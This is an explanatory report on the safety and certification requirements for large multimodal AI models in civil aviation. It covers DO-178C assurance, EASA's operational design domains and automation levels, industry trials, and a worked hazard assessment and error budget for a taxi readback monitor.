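# Safety and trustworthiness requirements for large multimodal models in civil aviation operations

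## What large multimodal models are and how aviation approves safety-related software

A large multimodal model is a general-purpose AI model that takes in several kinds of data, such as text, speech, images and sensor readings, and produces text or other output. Chatbots that can interpret a photograph or answer a spoken question are familiar examples. Airlines and researchers have proposed using these models to assist air traffic controllers, pilots, dispatchers and mechanics. Before a model can be used in safety-related work, someone has to show an aviation authority that it is safe enough. This is hard because aviation's methods for gaining confidence in software were designed for programs whose logic people wrote explicitly, which is not how large models are made.

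Three hypothetical systems illustrate the range of possible uses. A radio monitor at a busy airport compares the ground controller's taxi instructions with the pilots' readbacks (repetitions that let the controller check the instructions were understood). A flight-deck assistant summarises weather reports and notices about runways and equipment for a crew that has to divert. A maintenance assistant uses fault messages, manuals and inspection photographs to suggest where a mechanic should look.

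### How a large multimodal model works

In January 2026, Li, Wu and colleagues at China Southern Airlines published *AviationLMM*, a design for a single model that would cover all three jobs and more. They presented it as a vision, reported no tests, and wrote that no aviation model of this breadth existed. The design is still a good guide to how these models work because it follows the usual four stages: encode, align, fuse and decode.

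A neural network computes with numbers, so an encoder first turns each input, such as a stretch of speech, a photograph or a page of text, into long lists of numbers (embeddings), with similar lists for inputs with similar meaning. AviationLMM has separate encoders for six classes of input: audio, video, still images, text, measurements over time and space such as flight-recorder channels and radar tracks, and other data, including three-dimensional weather radar. Before encoding, other software removes noise from the audio, separates the speakers and aligns the sensor data in time.

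Alignment works out which inputs belong together. Suppose the audio contains "hold short of runway two seven" at 10:42:07, and the surface radar shows an aircraft still rolling towards that runway at 10:42:20. The two inputs have different sampling rates and different kinds of noise, and nothing in the raw data links the voice to the radar track. The model has to learn the link, partly from timing and position and partly by mapping both inputs into a shared embedding space. Li and colleagues also want each input to carry a confidence value based on signal quality, so that a poor or missing input counts for less.

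Fusion combines the aligned pieces into one description of the situation. The most common mechanism is attention. For each piece, the model computes a relevance score against every other piece, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average. After a few rounds, the numbers that represent the radio call also contain information about the aircraft it was meant for.

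A decoder then turns the fused description into something a person can use, such as a written alert, a spoken advisory, a marked-up map or a risk score. The text decoder is an adapted large language model. It writes one word or word fragment at a time, and at each step it computes the probability of each possible next word or fragment, given the inputs and what it has written so far.

All four stages depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Large models have billions of them, and training sets them in two steps. In pretraining, the first and by far the larger step, an algorithm adjusts the weights over a huge, broad body of data, typically by hiding part of the data and making the network predict it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, to fit the model to a field or a task. Li and colleagues discuss two text-only models, AviationGPT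 and AviationLLM, that were made by fine-tuning general language models on aviation documents. They also cite a fine-tuning method that adjusts only 0.04% of a model's parameters.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. A prompt is the instruction and material that the model receives when it is used, for instance "list every notice that affects landing at the alternate airport" together with the notices. The wording of a prompt can strongly affect the system's behaviour, so an authority would want the prompt held fixed as part of the design.

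The best-known defect of these models is hallucination, which is fluent output that the inputs or the facts do not support. For example, the flight-deck assistant might report that a runway is closed when no notice announces a closure. This happens because the decoder produces probable text. When the audio is garbled or the document does not cover the point, some continuation is still the most probable one, so the model produces an answer that reads just like a correct one.

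### How aviation gains confidence in ordinary software

Ordinary avionics software begins with a written requirement, such as "the system shall alert the crew when ground speed exceeds 30 knots on a taxiway." Engineers refine this into more detailed requirements, programmers write code to meet them, and a compiler turns the code into the file that the aircraft's computer runs. At every step, the developers record which item from the previous step each new item implements, and this record is called traceability. Verification means checking, by review, analysis and test, that the output of each step satisfies the output of the step before it.

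DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C, is the standard that organises all this for airborne software. Its first version dates from 1982 and the current one from 2011. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one means of compliance (a way to show that a requirement is met), but does not make it compulsory. An applicant (the organisation asking for approval) that chooses it should satisfy every objective for the software's level.

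The standard lists objectives but barely explains why meeting them should make software safe. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a paper by two NASA researchers, attempts to reconstruct the reasoning. It finds that the argument at the least demanding level depends on two claims: the software's requirements are a sound refinement of what the wider system needs, and the executable code satisfies those requirements. Both are needed because code can meet a bad requirement and still do the wrong thing. The higher levels add more layers between requirements and code, and more independence in the checking. The whole argument concerns correctness, and the standard relies completely on a separate safety assessment to determine whether correct behaviour is also safe.

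Holloway and Graydon also found that the standard often gives no reason why a set of objectives should suffice. This did little harm while everyone built software in roughly the same way. It is more of a problem when an applicant cannot meet an objective and wants to propose an alternative, because nobody can look up exactly what the objective was for.

Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, is ineffective for learned models. In the taxi example, the decision to sound the alert depends on two conditions, that the speed is above 30 knots and that the aircraft is on a taxiway. A single test in which the alert sounds will run every statement. Two tests, one with an alert and one without, cover both outcomes of the decision. The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), covers each decision point together with its individual conditions,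 as NASA explains. Here it takes three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one condition true, to show that each condition affects the outcome independently.

If tests based on the requirements never run some of the code, either a requirement is missing or the code should not be there. The aim is software that does what the requirements specify and nothing else. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, from a company that sells verification tools, explains that traceability and coverage together show that all implemented functions trace back to requirements.

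The amount of this work an applicant must do depends on how severe a malfunction could be. Applicants assess failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft, its occupants or other people that failures or errors cause or help to cause. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) grades failure conditions on large aeroplanes by severity and sets a target for each grade, and European guidance uses the same severity scale. The table shows the software level usually assigned to each grade, before any credit for a design that contains the error by other means. The counts of objectives are from Rapita Systems, and the coverage column follows Verifysoft's *DO-178C Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*.

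| Failure condition | Typical effect | Target, average probability per flight hour | Usual software level | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | None | None |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more crew workload | About 10⁻³ or less (no calculation required) | D | 26 | None |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in workload, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 | Statements |
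| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, crew too loaded to be relied on, a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 | Statements and decisions |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |

For catastrophic conditions there is a further rule: no single failure may cause one, whatever its probability.

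The one-in-a-billion figure has a simple origin, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in the guidance published alongside EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. Historically, operational and airframe causes produced about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of those. New designs should do no worse, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. The regulators then assumed, in EASA's own word "arbitrarily", that an aeroplane has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them:

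10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each.

Software in ground systems for air traffic control is graded on a parallel scale under DO-278A, which Holloway and Graydon describe as very similar to DO-178C, though it belongs to a different regulatory scheme. In Europe, EUROCONTROL's *Recommendations for A.N.S Software* already used software assurance levels in 2005, and another standard replaced it in 2009. The listener in the control tower would therefore be graded on much the same scale as the flight-deck assistant, with different names for the levels.

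The probabilities in the table apply to failures of systems, such as a sensor that stops working or a power supply that burns out. They do not mean that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. A coding error is present in every copy of the software from the first day and takes effect whenever an input triggers it. The FAA therefore defines errors as possible causes of failures, but not as failures themselves. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the applicant may instead use development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors. The severity of the possible effects determines how rigorous this work must be.

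Even specialists have had trouble with this distinction. EASA wrote in its *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017) that, for development errors, a target such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, for example level A. It had proposed to list this confidence among the formal safety objectives, but withdrew the proposal after Airbus objected and Boeing warned that readers might infer a link between the level and the probability of failure. Another commenter, Syiad Al-Duri, pointed out that a development error can defeat redundancy, because identical units share it. Likewise, if a learned model makes an error on a readback, a second copy used to cross-check it will make the same error.

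Under this distinction, a false summary from a large model counts as an error, because the model is working as built. Assurance therefore depends on the development process, which is where the difficulties with learned models begin.

### Where the method breaks down for learned models

The industry already knows about this mismatch. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examined whether the existing standards were compatible with machine learning. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, reports that SAE found traditional assurance insufficient on its own. The paper also describes where the difficulties lie.

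The chain breaks first at the requirements. An applicant can still write a high-level requirement, for example that the listener must catch some high percentage of wrong readbacks, but cannot refine it into detailed ones. No engineer writes the rule for recognising "hold short" through static in an unfamiliar accent. The listener learns this from training examples, so much of the real specification is in the data.

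Traceability is also lost in a neural network. In the taxi-speed program, the number 30 in the code traces to the number 30 in the requirement. A network weight of 0.0173 traces to no particular requirement because it contributes a little to many different outputs, and a reviewer learns nothing by inspecting it. The program that multiplies the weights by the inputs is ordinary software, and an applicant could trace and verify it to level A. That would show that the multiplication is correct, but not whether the model can tell runway 27 from runway 29.

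Structural coverage then stops being informative. The taxi program chooses between branches, but a network puts every input through essentially the same multiplications and additions. Every neuron therefore takes part to some degree every time, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can give 100% coverage. Replacing all the weights with random numbers and running the same test would still give 100% coverage.

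Developers can still test against the top-level requirement, but these tests provide less evidence than they do for conventional software. In the taxi program, a test at 35 knots also covers 40 and 45 knots because all three speeds take the same path through the code. A neural network has no such visible paths, so a correct answer on one input is weaker evidence that it will handle similar inputs correctly. Bezzecchi and colleagues rightly point out that learned models are not random and generally respond consistently to similar inputs. This is more reassuring for a small network with a fixed set of numerical inputs than for a large language model, where rewording a prompt can change the answer and many systems deliberately choose among probable words at random. Developers can turn off this random selection to make the output repeatable, which helps with testing, but the repeated output can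 still be a hallucination.

Another problem is that engineers train the model on powerful machines, but the finished model may have to run on a constrained avionics computer, where its numerical results can differ slightly. The main response to all of these problems is learning assurance, which uses evidence about the data, the training and the resulting performance where evidence about written logic is unavailable.

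### Which problems grow with size and generality

A useful comparison is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruise altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. The function is advisory, at level D, and the network had to meet the usual standard of rigour. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA and Collins agreed on a means of compliance for the function.

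Structural coverage is as useless for a large multimodal model as it is for the small network. Individual weights are unreadable in both.

Requirements are much harder to write for the large model. A recommended altitude is a single number that can presumably be compared with the slower algorithm's output. But two good dispatchers would summarize forty notices for a diverting crew differently, so someone has to decide which omissions count as errors before anyone can test for them.

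One property the FAA has discussed with industry is data completeness, which means that the data used to build a model must cover the domain of valid inputs. Engineers can define that domain and cover it systematically when the inputs are a handful of numbers, but they cannot do so for everything a pilot might say on the radio, let alone for every combination of speech and radar picture.

The size of these models widens the hardware gap. Li and colleagues propose running the encoders close to the sensors and, for most uses, the heavier stages in regional data centres. An applicant must then also assure the communication links and the delays they add. For the flight deck, they propose computing on the aircraft, with alerts within 100 to 500 milliseconds, but they give no measurements suggesting that such a model could meet that limit.

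A model's generality most undermines the assurance that software does nothing beyond its requirements. The cruise-altitude network can only recommend altitudes, but a pretrained general model has many abilities that no aviation requirement mentions, such as writing poems, giving legal advice or inventing a plausible maintenance procedure for a part that does not exist. In conventional software, reviewers flag code that has no requirement behind it, and the programmer removes it. A general model has no separate piece to remove, because it uses the same weights to process the manual and to invent the procedure. Fine-tuning and prompting narrow what the model usually does, but they do not reliably remove its other abilities, and testing cannot show that those abilities are gone.

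## Defining what the model is for and where it may be used

Nobody can reliably remove unwanted abilities from a general model's weights, so an applicant has to set limits in the software around the model and in a written definition of its use. EASA (2026), in a paper for the heads of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, suggests asking applicants for this definition before discussing detailed approval routes. The definition should describe the intended function, operational limits, human role, data sources, validation evidence and monitoring plan.

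The definition also affects whether the European framework covers the system. In June, EASA (2026) invited comments on a third issue of its concept paper, which sets out what the agency expects to require of AI. A blog post on the draft's opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the draft includes large language models but limits its scope to "artificial narrow intelligence", meaning systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. A general-purpose model arguably fits that description only after someone has given it a specific job.

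### Writing the intended function

"Assists controllers with radio communication" would be a poor intended function for the taxi listener. It could mean transcribing a call, correcting a pilot or choosing a taxi route, and errors in these have very different consequences. A usable version might read:

> The system compares each taxi instruction from the ground controller with the pilot's readback. If they differ in call sign, route, holding point or runway, it highlights the difference on the controller's display within two seconds. The controller still listens to every readback and decides whether to correct the pilot.

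A tester can use the four named items to decide what counts as an error. The time limit matters because an alert is useless once the aircraft has crossed the holding point. Under the last sentence, the airport may not treat the system as a replacement for the controller's own check.

In its second concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), EASA asks the applicant to first list every end user, with their role, responsibilities and assumed training, and then each user's goals and tasks with the system. The applicant uses these lists to write a concept of operations, which describes scenario by scenario how people and the system divide the work. Some scenarios must show the system performing badly. For the listener, one should cover a stuck microphone that blocks the frequency, and describe whether the display warns that the listener has lost the audio or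 just stops showing alerts.

The applicant also breaks the system into functions and decides which ones need AI. In the listener, a model could turn the audio into a call sign, a route and a holding point, and a few lines of ordinary code could compare them. The comparison would then be traceable in the usual way, though the speech recognition would not.

EASA suggests that authorities ask, among other things, what the system should not be used for. This question matters much more for a general model than for a single-purpose network. Design can enforce some prohibitions. For example, a controller cannot ask the listener whether a runway is clear if it has no text box. Other prohibitions depend on users' behaviour, such as the rule that nobody should treat the listener's silence as confirmation that a readback was correct. A missed error and a correct readback look the same on the display.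 Training can discourage controllers from relying on silence, but the safety assessment should assume that some will do so anyway.

### Declaring the operating conditions

The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the whole system may operate, including geography and weather. The operational design domain (ODD) refines these conditions for the AI part, in enough detail to guide the choice of data. For the listener, the operational domain might be one ground frequency at one airport, in English. The ODD would add the range of audio quality, the speed of speech, the mix of accents, the call sign formats and the amount of overlap between calls.

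*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that carmakers use "operational design domain" for the operating conditions of the whole vehicle. A supplier with a background in driverless cars could therefore deliver a document with the right title but too little detail.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the 2026 draft calls the two domains a "proxy" for traceability. The applicant cannot trace an output to a rule, but can show that the model produced it within the declared conditions. This is a much weaker assurance, because a model can still be wrong in conditions its developers planned for.

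EASA also wants the domain to reflect dependencies between parameters, so that the permitted range of one can vary with the value of another. For example, controllers tend to speak faster in heavy traffic, when calls also overlap more. A developer who tests fast speech and overlapping calls separately could miss a combination that occurs daily.

Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) found that EASA sets objectives for these documents but gives little guidance on how to write them. They propose five steps: write the concept of operations, define the operational domain, break the system into functions, derive the operational design domain (ODD), and use the ODD to choose the model's inputs. Both domains are written as tables, and the ODD gives each parameter's range and distribution. The team tried this method on PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks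 to compress a very large body of precalculated advice. The resulting ODD was more detailed than others for the same use.

That is useful evidence for the method, but collision avoidance is a favourable case, because its inputs are numbers rather than sentences.

Part of the language problem is still manageable. Suppose an airport handles 300 call signs a day and has 200 usable taxi routes and 10 holding points. If every combination were possible, there would be

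300 × 200 × 10 = 600,000 instructions.

Standard phraseology makes most radio traffic regular, so a computer could generate all of the standard calls, and developers could add sampled accents, wordings and noise. But pilots also make irregular calls, such as "We've got a hot brake, can we just sit here a minute?" These calls often come when something has gone wrong, which is when a misunderstanding is most dangerous.

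Detecting that an input lies outside the domain is also hard. One line of code can check whether a speed or distance is in range, but checking a sentence generally requires another learned model, which makes errors of its own. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warned that at the limits of the ODD an AI system may stop answering, or may offer "made-up solutions" without telling the user.

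Measurable properties of text, such as its language, length and format, are not enough to identify which texts a model can read correctly. Two notices can have the same format and length while one closes a runway and the other closes it "except for arrivals with prior permission". A model might read the first correctly but misread the second.

EASA expects the ODD to guide the selection of training data. This is also difficult with a large general model, because another company chose most of that data before the applicant wrote the ODD. The ODD can still govern the fine-tuning and test data, but not the pretraining data.

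The applicant should narrow the input as far as the job allows, for example by fixing the prompt, restricting the model to approved documents and a list of message types, and having the system mark everything else as "not checked". The definition should also name the exact version of the model, because if a cloud supplier replaced it with a newer one without notice, the operator would be using a system that nobody had assessed. EASA told Halldale that its proposed rules do not permit learning during operations, and that developers must introduce model updates through a controlled and documented process.

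### How much authority the model has

EASA classifies AI systems by how much decision authority passes from people to the AI. The table takes level 0 from EASA's 2026 description, and the sub-levels and most of the examples from the 2024 concept paper.

| AI level | What the AI does | Authority of the user | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Not applicable | Background processing of sensor data |
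| 1A | Helps the user gather or analyse information | Full | Sorting or predicting information for a display |
| 1B | Helps the user choose between options | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A | Carries out actions under the user's direction | Full | Configuring the aircraft for an approach |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares tasks with the user, who supervises | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in a reduced crew |
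| 3A | Decides and acts, while a person can override it when alerted | Limited | A fleet of drones with one supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | An operation without a supervisor |

The same model weights can be used at almost any of these levels. If the listener only stores transcripts for monthly statistics, it is at level 0. If it shows the controller a live transcript or highlights a mismatch, it is at level 1A. If it proposes a correction, such as "negative, hold short of runway two seven", and the controller decides whether to say it, it is at level 1B. If it sends the correction itself while the controller can check and stop every message, it is at level 2A. If it takes over some of the decisions about which pilots to correct, sharing the work with the controller as traffic changes, it is at level 2B. At level 3A, it would issue instructions on its own,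 and the controller would step in only after an alert.

A system with a button that lets the controller approve and send a suggested correction could be classed as level 1 or level 2A. EASA's 2024 paper puts a system at level 2A if it carries out an action automatically, even when the user made the decision. But a note in the same guidance says that level 1 systems may also carry out actions automatically, and that this is irrelevant to the classification. The paper says to assume the higher level in case of doubt, so an applicant whose system has a send button should plan for level 2A.

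The level also reflects the system's highest capability and stays fixed, so switching off automatic sending during busy periods would not lower it. But EASA warns against splitting the system into tiny functions and classifying each one. For example, the listener automatically identifies which of two voices is the pilot's, but no controller would supervise that step, so it does not raise the level. It seems reasonable to treat a general model's unused abilities the same way, provided the surrounding software gives them no route to the user or the radio.

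Some pilots would allow AI only at level 1. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers, and cautioned against rules that give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, said in the same article that EASA expects no approvals at levels 2 or 3A before 2035.

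The severity of errors needs to be assessed separately from the level, because a low-level system can still pose a serious risk. For example, a level 1A display that shows the wrong runway can badly mislead a controller.

### Definition sheets for the three cases

These sheets are illustrative. A real applicant would put numbers on most of the entries and explain where the numbers came from.

| | Taxi listener | Flight-deck assistant | Maintenance assistant |
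|---|---|---|---|
| User | Ground controller | Airline crew of two | Mechanic in an approved maintenance organisation |
| Intended function | Highlight differences between a taxi instruction and its readback | Summarise weather and notices for possible diversion airports, with links to the original text | Suggest where to inspect, using fault messages, photographs and the manual, and cite the manual page |
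| Decision it may influence | Whether to correct the pilot | Where to divert | Where to look first |
| Prohibited uses | Confirming readbacks by silence; checking take-off or landing clearances | Calculating fuel or landing distance | Ruling out damage; giving limits or torque values without the manual; releasing an aircraft to service |
| Operational domain | One airport, one ground frequency, English | Named aircraft types and regions, with a working data link | Named aircraft types, with the current manual revision |
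| ODD | Audio quality, speech rate, accents, call-sign formats, overlapping calls | Notice and weather formats, age of reports, number and length of notices | Fault-code formats, image resolution, lighting, camera angle, surface type |
| Response outside the domain | Show "not checked" | Show the original text without a summary | Send the mechanic to the manual's own procedure |
| AI level | 1A | 1B | 1B |

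The flight-deck assistant's level is debatable. Its summaries organise information for the crew, which belongs at level 1A. But a crew in a hurry will favour the airport that looks best in the summary, so omitting an airport's runway closure in effect recommends that airport. The tie-breaker therefore points to level 1B.

### When the system is a tool in an approved organisation

The maintenance assistant is a ground-based tool that an approved organisation uses in its own work. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* describes a separate EASA workstream on trustworthy AI tools. EASA's 2026 paper proposes a way to decide which of these tools need qualification, a formal demonstration that a tool is fit for its purpose. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification,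 the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

Verifying the assistant's output "fully" and "independently" is demanding. Suppose the assistant suggests inspecting a particular hydraulic line, and the mechanic finds no leak. The mechanic has verified that suggestion, but a cracked bracket that the assistant never mentioned could still go unnoticed. To verify the output fully, the mechanic would have to complete the manual's troubleshooting procedure regardless of the suggestions. For the check to be independent, a second inspector should examine the original photograph before seeing the assistant's markings on it.

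The filter therefore removes much of the commercial appeal. A summary saves a dispatcher little time if they have to read all forty notices to check it. The assistant can still help a mechanic find the fault sooner by putting the most likely one first. An organisation that wants to skip the remaining checks is relying on the tool and should expect to qualify it.

### What companies and researchers are trying

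Research on AI for aviation safety is growing quickly. *Enhancing aviation safety with artificial intelligence* (Yiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 175 studies and counted 46 publications in 2024, about 13 of which (28.3%) involved large language models. Of the 175 studies, 93 covered flight operations, 54 covered accident or incident analysis, and 25 covered air traffic control or management. The review excluded maintenance and ideas that nobody had implemented, so its counts do not show how common maintenance assistants are.

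Companies report the most practical use in maintenance. At an EASA conference in August 2025, the Lufthansa Group presented a troubleshooting assistant that uses a large language model (EASA, 2025). The group was investigating it under an Innovation Partnership Contract, which lets a company explore an idea with EASA but does not amount to approval. Its subsidiary Lufthansa Industry Solutions has had an AI Maintenance Assistant evaluated by the testing company TÜV SÜD and the risk firm Calvin Risk. Lufthansa Industry Solutions' *High legal certainty when using AI in maintenance* reports that the product already meets key parts of the EU AI Act. The Act is Europe's general law on AI, and meeting parts of it does not give a product aviation approval.

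Another Lufthansa product shows how a tool can move up the levels. Lufthansa Technik sells software that uses generative AI to prepare aircraft logbook data and helps technicians find repeated defects in it. Sorting logbook entries looks like level 1A, but Aviation Week's *Lufthansa Technik Debuts Aviatar's First AI Tool* reports that the company expects the software eventually to generate troubleshooting recommendations, which would be level 1B. The intended function would then need rewriting, even if the model and the screen stayed much the same.

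The software vendor Nagarro says its conversational assistant supports engineering decisions across five airlines. It says the assistant uses OpenAI's models to answer from official technical documents and passes difficult faults to human experts. The model can still misread even good sources, so the status of such a tool depends on whether engineers check its answers.

Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning* reports that the airline began deploying a maintenance-planning platform called AISmartPlan in 2026. The platform uses AI but might not contain a language model, so its deployment is weak evidence about the systems discussed here.

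Flight-deck projects are mostly at the stage of trials and demonstrations. FOR-DEC AI, from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. The company says "the pilot remains the decision-maker", according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and this role suggests level 1B. In its pitch to investors, the company cites validation in its Airbus A350 simulator before any operational rollout. The system was also one of ten finalists in EASA's AI Olympics in September 2026, but a place in the final is not a safety finding. The contest accepted the first 50 eligible entries, according to EASA's announcement.

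At an internal hackathon, Lufthansa Group staff proposed a modest real-world counterpart to the flight-deck assistant's work with notices, using a language model to convert them into a machine-readable format. This is a narrower task than summarising notices and easier to check, because a reviewer can compare each field with the original text.

Two European research projects have gone further by testing AI-based assistants with pilots. Collins Aerospace presented one of them, JARVIS, at the 2025 conference. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes how DLR assessed the JARVIS assistant in three phases of flight to see how it affected pilots' awareness, workload and decisions. Honeywell presented the other, DARWIN, at the same conference. DLR's *DARWIN* reports that the project has completed validation flight trials, which DLR considers to have confirmed that the system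 can reduce workload and support future single-pilot flights. Both projects describe their systems as AI-based assistants, a much broader category than large multimodal models.

DARWIN also differs from the three cases here in its purpose. SESAR JU's *Digital Assistants for Reducing Workload and Increasing Collaboration* lists replacing the second pilot's cross-check of the captain and detecting an incapacitated pilot among the problems DARWIN addresses. In a crew of two, the other pilot may notice an assistant's mistake. With a single pilot, the assistant would do part of that other pilot's job, and its definition would have to cover what happens when both the pilot and the assistant miss the same error.

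## Working out how often the model may be wrong

Once the intended function is written down, the applicant can use a hazard assessment to work out how often the system may fail at it. The assessor lists the ways an output could be wrong, traces each one to its effect on aircraft and people, and limits how often it may happen based on the severity of that effect. The developer then has to show evidence that the system meets these limits.

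Conventional software gets an assurance level but no failure rate of its own. Under EASA's 2024 concept paper, where a safety assessment is quantitative, testing a machine-learning model should also give a conservative estimate of how often each kind of model error will occur. EASA admits in a footnote that connecting machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is challenging and needs more research.

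Under EASA's general standard, AI should pose no more risk than an equivalent traditional system. The taxi listener has no obvious equivalent, so the natural comparison is a controller who listens to readbacks unaided.

### From a wrong output to its worst credible effect

A model's output can leave something out, give a wrong value, contain something invented or arrive too late. For each of these failures, the assessor looks for the worst credible effect, meaning the worst outcome that could realistically follow in service. For example, if a crew taxis onto a runway by mistake at a busy airport, another aircraft could well be about to land, so a collision is a credible effect. The examples in the table are illustrative.

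| System | Error | Would the user notice in time? | Worst credible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi listener | Omission: no alert for a wrong runway | No, silence looks normal | Collision on the runway |
| | Wrong value: the alert names the wrong aircraft | Perhaps, if that crew queries the correction | The crew that erred continues, and a collision follows |
| | Invented content: "hold short" filled in where the audio was garbled | No | Collision on the runway |
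| | Late output: alert after the aircraft has passed the holding point | Yes, but too late to stop it | Collision, unless the controller sends the landing aircraft around |
| Flight-deck assistant | Omission: a runway closure left out | Only by reading the original notices | Arrival at an unusable airport with little fuel |
| | Wrong value: visibility of 800 metres given as 8,000 | Perhaps only on the approach | Failed approach with little fuel |
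| | Invented content: a closure that no notice announces | Perhaps, by following the link | Crew with a fire on board passes the nearest usable airport |
| | Late output: summary arrives after the crew must choose | Yes | Higher workload |
| Maintenance assistant | Omission: a crack left unmarked in a photograph | Only if someone else inspects the part | Part fails in flight |
| | Wrong value: manual page for a different version of the part | Probably, from the part number | Faulty repair |
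| | Invented content: a step that the manual does not contain | Yes, if the mechanic opens the manual | Faulty repair |
| | Late output: answer arrives after work has begun | Yes | Delayed departure |

Whether anyone notices an error matters as much as how bad its effect could be. A crew whose summary is late can read the original notices, at the cost of some extra work. A crew whose summary omits a closure has no reason to look. The assessor therefore needs a separate figure for undetected errors:

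undetected error rate = model error rate × share of errors that nobody notices in time.

If the flight-deck assistant gets one summary in 100 wrong and the crew catches nine in ten of those errors, one summary in 1,000 misleads them. The applicant needs evidence for both the model's error rate and the crew's detection rate.

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2015) describes an undetected readback error at Naha in 2012. The controller told a China Eastern crew, "Hold short of Runway One Eight. Report when ready." The crew thought they had been told to line up on the runway. Their readback began with an unintelligible sound and ended "Runway One Eight, report ready." The controller, who was listening over a loudspeaker without a headset, did not notice the mistake. About 20 seconds later, the aircraft crossed the holding position when another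 aircraft was 2.7 nautical miles from landing. Eleven seconds after that, the controller told the arriving aircraft to go around, and nobody was hurt.

Those 20 seconds help set the limit for late output, because an alert two seconds after the readback would have left time to correct the crew, but one 20 seconds after would not have.

The garbled sound at Naha also came just where the words "hold short" should have been. A simple rule requiring those words would have raised an alert, but a large model that also receives the controller's instruction might fill the gap with the words that usually come next. People do something similar, and the Board thought it somewhat likely that the controller missed the error partly because she assumed the crew had read back her instruction correctly.

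Even a perfect listener would not prevent every runway incursion (an unauthorised entry onto a runway). In January 2024 a coast guard aircraft entered a runway at Tokyo's Haneda airport and a landing airliner collided with it. The controller had told the crew to taxi to a holding position, but the captain thought he was to enter the runway and hold there, according to *Japan Transport Safety Board to Make Further Analysis of Runway Collision*. Airways, an aviation magazine, reports that reading back and confirming the instruction did not prevent the error. A paper from Japan published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, says the tower did not know the aircraft was on the runway. When a crew repeats the right words but misunderstands them, the listener has nothing to flag, so the assessment cannot count that kind of accident among those the listener would prevent.

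### An error budget for the taxi listener

An error budget starts with how often the system will be used. The figures here are assumptions for a large airport. The two readback rates come from older studies of US towers. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) cites those studies and describes work on a very similar system at the US research organisation MITRE.

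| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Aircraft movements per day | 1,000 |
| Critical taxi instructions per movement | 3 |
| Readbacks that are wrong | 1% (the studies found 1% or less) |
| Wrong readbacks that the controller does not correct | 40% |

This gives

1,000 × 3 × 365 = 1,095,000 critical instructions a year.

If the listener mishandles one instruction in 1,000, it makes about three errors a day at this airport, or more than a thousand a year, even though 99.9% accuracy would be impressive in most uses of speech recognition. At one in a million, it makes about one error a year.

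These errors are not equally serious. A mistake on a correct readback causes a false alert, while a mistake on a wrong readback can leave the controller unwarned. The number of wrong readbacks is

1,095,000 × 1% = 10,950 a year, or 30 a day.

The controller alone would leave 40% of them uncorrected, which is 4,380 a year, or 12 a day. If the listener misses one in ten of those, 438 a year would still go uncorrected.

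Chen and colleagues estimate that there is one runway incursion for every 163,000 uncorrected readback errors. At that rate, the example airport would have an incursion about every 37 years without the listener and about every 370 years with it.

This estimate is rough. It multiplies one readback error per hour per frequency by two frequencies and about 500 towers, and reaches 163,000 only if every tower operates around the clock. If some towers close at night, there would be fewer errors, so each error would be more dangerous than the estimate implies. The estimate also averages over all readback errors, including wrong radio frequencies, whereas the budget covers only critical taxi instructions.

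The readback rates are even less certain. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of approach control in which pilots made errors in 6% of readbacks and controllers missed 92% of those errors, though they note that a different method may explain the gap. At those rates, the airport would have about 60,000 uncorrected errors a year instead of 4,380. An applicant should therefore measure both rates at the airport concerned before debating the listener's performance to three decimal places.

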